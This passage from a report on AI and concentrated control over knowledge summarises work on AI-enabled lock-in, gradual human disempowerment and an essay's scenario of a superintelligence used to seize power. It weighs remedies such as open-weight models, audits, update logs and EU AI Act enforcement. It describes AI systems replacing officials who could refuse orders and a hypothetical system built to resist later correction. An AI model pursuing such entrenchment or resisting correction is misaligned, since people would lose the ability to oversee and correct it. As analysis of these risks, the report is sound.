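
In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could make both kinds of people irrelevant. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

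An institution trying to make its control over knowledge permanent would first have to preserve its goals. Written constitutions leave room for reinterpretation because their writers can't answer questions about new situations. An AI system that had learned the founders' views in detail could answer them, and engineers could store copies of it in many places. If each copy of an instruction independently has a 1% chance of containing an error, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000.

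This arithmetic works only if the copies fail independently. A system might store its values perfectly and still come to interpret them differently as it learned more about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest checking major decisions with a fresh copy that has had no chance to drift, or taking a vote among copies with different experiences. If learning still threatened to change the system's values, the institution could forbid the kind of reasoning responsible. In the extreme case, it could protect those values by halting philosophy and technological progress altogether, but this would also end the search for knowledge that might correct them.

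The institution would also need loyal enforcers and protection from rivals. The historical causes of instability that Finnveden and colleagues list match the cases above closely:

| What has weakened control | Example | How AGI might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign rivals | Presses in Geneva, geneticists abroad | A dominant institution leaves no independent country outside its reach |
| A leader's death | Stalin in 1953 | AI systems don't age, and copies can replace any that fail |
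| New technology | Paper and printing | The institution gets each invention first, or stops invention |
| Supporters who turn | The Central Committee in 1964 | AI systems replace the officials and soldiers who could refuse |

Succession may matter less than people expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Lysenko's career fits Sandberg's estimate better, since he found a new protector after Stalin died and lost power only when that protector's colleagues rebelled. Replacing a leader's colleagues with obedient AI systems would therefore probably do more to keep a regime in power than making the leader immortal.

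Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in differently from how this report has used the term so far. They consider a feature of the future locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out falls sharply. By that definition, a society that settles on good values after long reflection may count as locked in even if it would still listen to a new argument. They also point out that some stability could be good. For example, an institution might protect basic rights against everything except democratic votes or moral reflection, which would lock in those means of correction.

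### Institutions that no longer need people

People could lose control even if nobody planned a permanent regime. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to run them. People influence a government by voting, but also because it needs their taxes, labour and willingness to obey orders. If AI supplied all three, elections could continue while the government had much less reason to care about the results.

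A government funded by oil depends less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if most tax revenue comes from AI companies. But an oil state still needs human soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. An AI security force might never refuse, and could predict protests. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws too complicated for citizens to understand without another AI system.

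The Soviet physicists' letter carried weight because the state needed them for nuclear weapons and satellites. The military value of nuclear research had already protected physics from a conference like the one that condemned genetics. A government whose AI systems could design the weapons would have had much less reason to listen to them.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an idea after those communities were gone. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting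 could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that behaviour a model produces by accident can outlast the model.

Using one institution to fix another may only move the problem. If AI took most jobs and the government supported everyone with payments funded by taxes on AI, people would depend on the government for income, but it would no longer depend on taxing their earnings. Likewise, a state that protected citizens from manipulative AI content would gain more power over what they read. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

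### What has to be true, and what might prevent it

Permanent control by a single institution, as Finnveden and colleagues describe it, rests on four premises:

1. AI systems can do every job the institution depends on, including policing, soldiering and research.
2. Its controllers can give those systems the intended goals and prevent them from drifting.
3. The institution has military and economic dominance that nobody can contest, at least for a time.
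4. It wants to keep that dominance.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on the first premise, continued improvement in AI, and enough competition that whoever keeps people in charge falls behind. It does not require a dominant institution or a plan. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because mass unemployment or a political revolt could interrupt progress long before AI had replaced everyone.

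Rivalry between companies and states is good evidence against the third premise. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), describes a scenario in which the head of a US military research programme develops the first such system and decides to seize power. The essay argues that the ASI could defeat either an army sent by the president or a law passed by Congress. A commenter replied that a contested outcome is more likely than a monopoly because dozens of serious competitors in hostile jurisdictions are racing at once.

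The same rivalry strengthens the argument that people could lose control gradually. A general who insists on human approval for every strike may lose to one who doesn't, and a company that keeps human managers may lose to one that replaces them with AI. So competition could prevent any one party from taking permanent control while also reducing the control people have in general. Treaties that slowed the race would help against this gradual loss, but the organisation that enforced them might become the dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe.

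Errors might bring down a regime that ignored evidence, since harvests can fail regardless of official doctrine. But Lysenko's rise after the famine suggests that failure alone doesn't lead to correction. For a mistake to be corrected, someone has to suffer from it, understand its cause and have the power to act. A very rich regime could also survive many mistakes that would have ruined the Soviet Union. Errors in building the AI are a more serious obstacle to entrenched control, since the second premise assumes that the problem of giving AI systems the intended goals has been solved. Finnveden and colleagues expect that this is possible with enough time and effort, but warn that without a solution the likely result is rule by AI systems that nobody intended, rather than a return to normal politics.

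Superior capability also doesn't guarantee control. The commenter pointed out that the United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't establish stable government. People inside an organisation may also leak or sabotage its plans, and data centres need electricity and staff from the country around them. These are strong reasons to doubt that someone with brilliant software but few robots could seize power early. They lose force as machines take over the staff's work, because people can't remove an institution from power by withdrawing cooperation it no longer needs.

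People have the most power to reverse a concentration of control while it still depends on them, which is also when the danger is hardest to see. Finnveden and colleagues note that a regime needn't become permanent all at once. It might first work to last a few decades, then use that time to make itself secure for centuries.

### How concentrated control is now

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail them by some months. The group of leading companies is small, but none has a monopoly, and their ranking changes often.

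Each chatbot's share of users matters less than whether users could leave a source that had gone wrong and whether the alternative would give them different answers. User share is an incomplete measure of concentration because many people use several chatbots, while others read Google's AI Overviews without having chosen a chatbot.

For most questions of fact, it matters little if open-weight models lag the leading ones by some months. Someone who doubts a company's answer about a vaccine or a war can ask a slightly older open-weight model and learn just as much. The lag matters more for power. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that wide distribution could protect democracy only if each new generation of AI is too weak to overpower all the copies of the previous one. If progress became fast enough, a generation only a few months ahead might be able to overpower them.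 The essay also points out that the most capable models need supercomputers to run, so publishing a model's parameters doesn't let everyone use it.

An individual can switch to a second chatbot in a minute, often for free, but leaves behind whatever the first one has learned about them. Marchal and colleagues expect future systems to remember a user's habits and goals over years, which would make switching harder. Switching is already harder for institutions. When the Pentagon ordered the removal of Claude, it allowed 180 days. A government that had connected one system to its tax records, benefits and courts might need far longer, as well as officials who still knew how to do the work themselves.

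The alternatives may also share the original's mistakes. Statisticians have a simple formula for how many independent opinions a group of equally reliable sources is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. If r is 0.1, three models are worth 2.5 independent ones. If r is 0.6, three models are worth about 1.4, and ten are worth only about 1.6. When errors are strongly correlated, adding developers adds very little independent evidence.

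How closely rival models' answers correlate seems to vary a great deal by subject. Grok and OpenAI's GPT chose opposite parties in most of the election races that Convovo tested, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models leaned the same way when asked about China's government in Chinese. Marchal and colleagues argue that overlapping training data and similar objectives could produce an epistemic "monoculture", in which most systems frame problems and weigh evidence in the same way. They give reasons to expect this but don't measure it.

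Today's AI companies don't have a monopoly of knowledge like the medieval Church's. Independent libraries, laboratories and newspapers still exist, and the companies criticize one another's products. The weak point is the text that every developer uses, because competition between developers won't remove a mistake that enters it.

### What each remedy would interrupt

Different remedies act on different parts of the problem, and none acts on all of them:

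| Remedy | What it would interrupt | What it would leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | One owner's power to change or withdraw a system for everyone | The original developer's choice of training data |
| Publicly run models | Dependence on companies' commercial interests | Dependence on whoever governs the public body |
| Visible sources | The repetition of one claim as if it had several origins | The system's choice of which sources to show |
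| Outside audits and update logs | Steering that users can't see | The owner's power to steer, unless someone can impose a penalty |
| Protected archives | The replacement of original records by AI-written text | The need for people to keep producing new records |
| Portable user data | The cost of leaving a system | Mistakes that every system shares |

Open-weight models are the closest equivalent to the presses in Geneva. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't alter their copies, and a university can retrain one to remove a slant. But running a model independently doesn't change what it has learned. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a library that adopted one to escape an American company's influence might take on the Chinese state's preferences instead. A downloaded model also has no information about events after its training unless someone connects it to new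 sources.

A publicly run model could answer questions that no company profits from answering, such as those in a language with few speakers. Without protection from the government that paid for it, the model would only move control from a company to the state. That protection could come from a board with members from several parties and a budget fixed for years.

*How should AI knowledge be governed?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of public control for AI tutors. Students already ask chatbots whether they have understood a subject, but a teacher who notices that a model keeps giving a misleading explanation of fractions cannot correct it. Li and colleagues would put the teaching plan in a separate map that people can read. The map records which ideas a student must learn first, which mistakes are common and which intermediate steps help. AI may suggest changes, but teachers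 and other experts accept or reject them. Each entry lists its contributor and evidence, and the map can show several routes where experts disagree.

This would give teachers something specific to correct, much as an editor can correct a sentence on Wikipedia. It would work only if the model followed the map, which someone would have to test. The approach also suits school mathematics better than news or politics, where people may disagree on what the basic ideas are.

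Marchal and colleagues at Google propose a wider set of protections. AI agents would carry credentials that record their owner, model version and main training data. Cryptographic signatures would show who made a piece of content and with which tools. When one agent consulted another, both would log the request, the answer and its sources. If the agents contradicted each other, a third agent could examine the logs.

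These records could keep people from counting the same evidence more than once. A reader who sees that five reports come from one chatbot's answer knows to treat them as one. But the records can't show whether the original claim is true. Marchal and colleagues also admit that a model's account of its own reasoning may be a plausible story made up afterwards. Long explanations may make people trust a system more without checking it.

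Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that tracking authors can also be abused. A government could use the same metadata to find whoever wrote a forbidden pamphlet. The smugglers who carried books into France relied on officials not knowing where every page came from. A safer system would verify which machine produced a text without revealing who requested it.

Marchal and colleagues also suggest "knowledge sanctuaries", collections of scientific, historical and cultural records that people have checked and protected from alteration. Libraries, universities and heritage organisations in many countries would maintain them. People could compare a model's answers with these records, some of which would predate the model. Those who choose the records would also have some power, so several collections under different governments would be safer than one official archive.

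To allow outside checks, Marchal and colleagues propose public logs of significant model updates and open retraction of false outputs. An auditor could then ask a model thousands of questions before and after each update and publish the differences in its answers, which no ordinary user can do. Such tests would make it easier to enforce companies' published promises about their models. Marchal and colleagues also suggest testing whole networks of AI agents before release. In one simulation, somebody would try to delete the evidence of a historical event, and researchers would see whether the network detected and repaired the loss. This would directly test whether a mistake or a deliberate lie could be reversed, although a simulation can't establish how real institutions would behave.

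Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring how much control people still have. Researchers could track the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, or the share of widely read material that people write. Tracking these shares would not stop a loss of control by itself, but it could help people notice one while they still had the power to respond.

Limiting the precision of AI advice, as Acemoglu and colleagues propose, would keep more people producing their own knowledge, but it would not change who owns the AI systems.

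### What the European Commission can do

Audits have more effect when somebody can punish a company for failing them. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

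The Act requires companies to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. It doesn't let the Commission decide what a chatbot should say about a war or an election. Waight and colleagues found that state-scripted news mostly reaches training data through other websites, so a summary that lists the main sources could miss it.

The Commission comes closest to controlling content through the Act's rules on the most capable models. Companies must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include serious harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. The accompanying code of practice lists harmful manipulation among these risks. The Commission might therefore be able to act against a model that deceived voters on a large scale. It probably couldn't act against a model that steadily slanted its answers using accurate statements, even though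 this could influence more people over time.

Wider powers would carry the risk that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If the Commission could order companies to correct slanted answers, it would have to decide which answers were neutral, and 27 countries would depend on its judgement. Powers to inspect and publish are safer because they let citizens and rival companies draw their own conclusions. Even these powers can favour large companies if compliance is expensive, much as the taxes on paper favoured *The Times*.

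### The price of spreading control

Ending a monopoly of knowledge has often done harm. Innis blamed printing for the "savage religious wars" of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and thought that better communication could make people understand one another less. He probably blamed printing too much, since princes also fought over territory and money. But the presses that let Luther challenge the pope also let each side produce propaganda against the other. Printing also led to new concentrations of power, and by 1947 Innis was worried about newspaper owners and advertisers.

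Misuse is the most immediate risk of spreading AI. A model that can help a biologist design a vaccine may also help someone design a pathogen, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have copied it. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* concludes that distributing the most powerful AI probably isn't worth the danger, even though its main concern is dictatorship. The essay also considers building a superintelligent system that protects democracy and refuses orders to end it. Such a system would have to resist later changes, so nobody could repair a mistake in its design. It also warns that making liberal democracy permanent would rule out any better form of government people might discover.

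A slower harm is the loss of common facts. If every political party, church and company ran its own model, people might no longer agree on what had happened, let alone what to do about it. During an epidemic, for example, a country benefits when most people accept the same figures for deaths and infections. Marchal and colleagues say that protecting a shared base of evidence might require some centralised moderation, but admit that this is difficult because cultures differ over what counts as evidence and authority.

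People can share facts without sharing a source. Astronomers in rival countries agree on the date of the next eclipse because each can calculate it and then watch the sky. This kind of agreement is more trustworthy than agreement between users of one chatbot, and it survives if any one observatory starts publishing false data. It also costs more, because several institutions have to do the same work.

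The dangers of misuse come mainly from spreading powerful capabilities, not the means of checking them. Publishing a model that can design pathogens gives every user that ability, but letting outside auditors question the model, or keeping dated records of its answers in a dozen countries, doesn't give anyone a weapon. Governments could therefore restrict the most dangerous models while opening them to many independent inspectors. Before the systems they inspect could operate without human cooperation, the inspectors would need legal protection and funding that neither the company nor a single government could withdraw.
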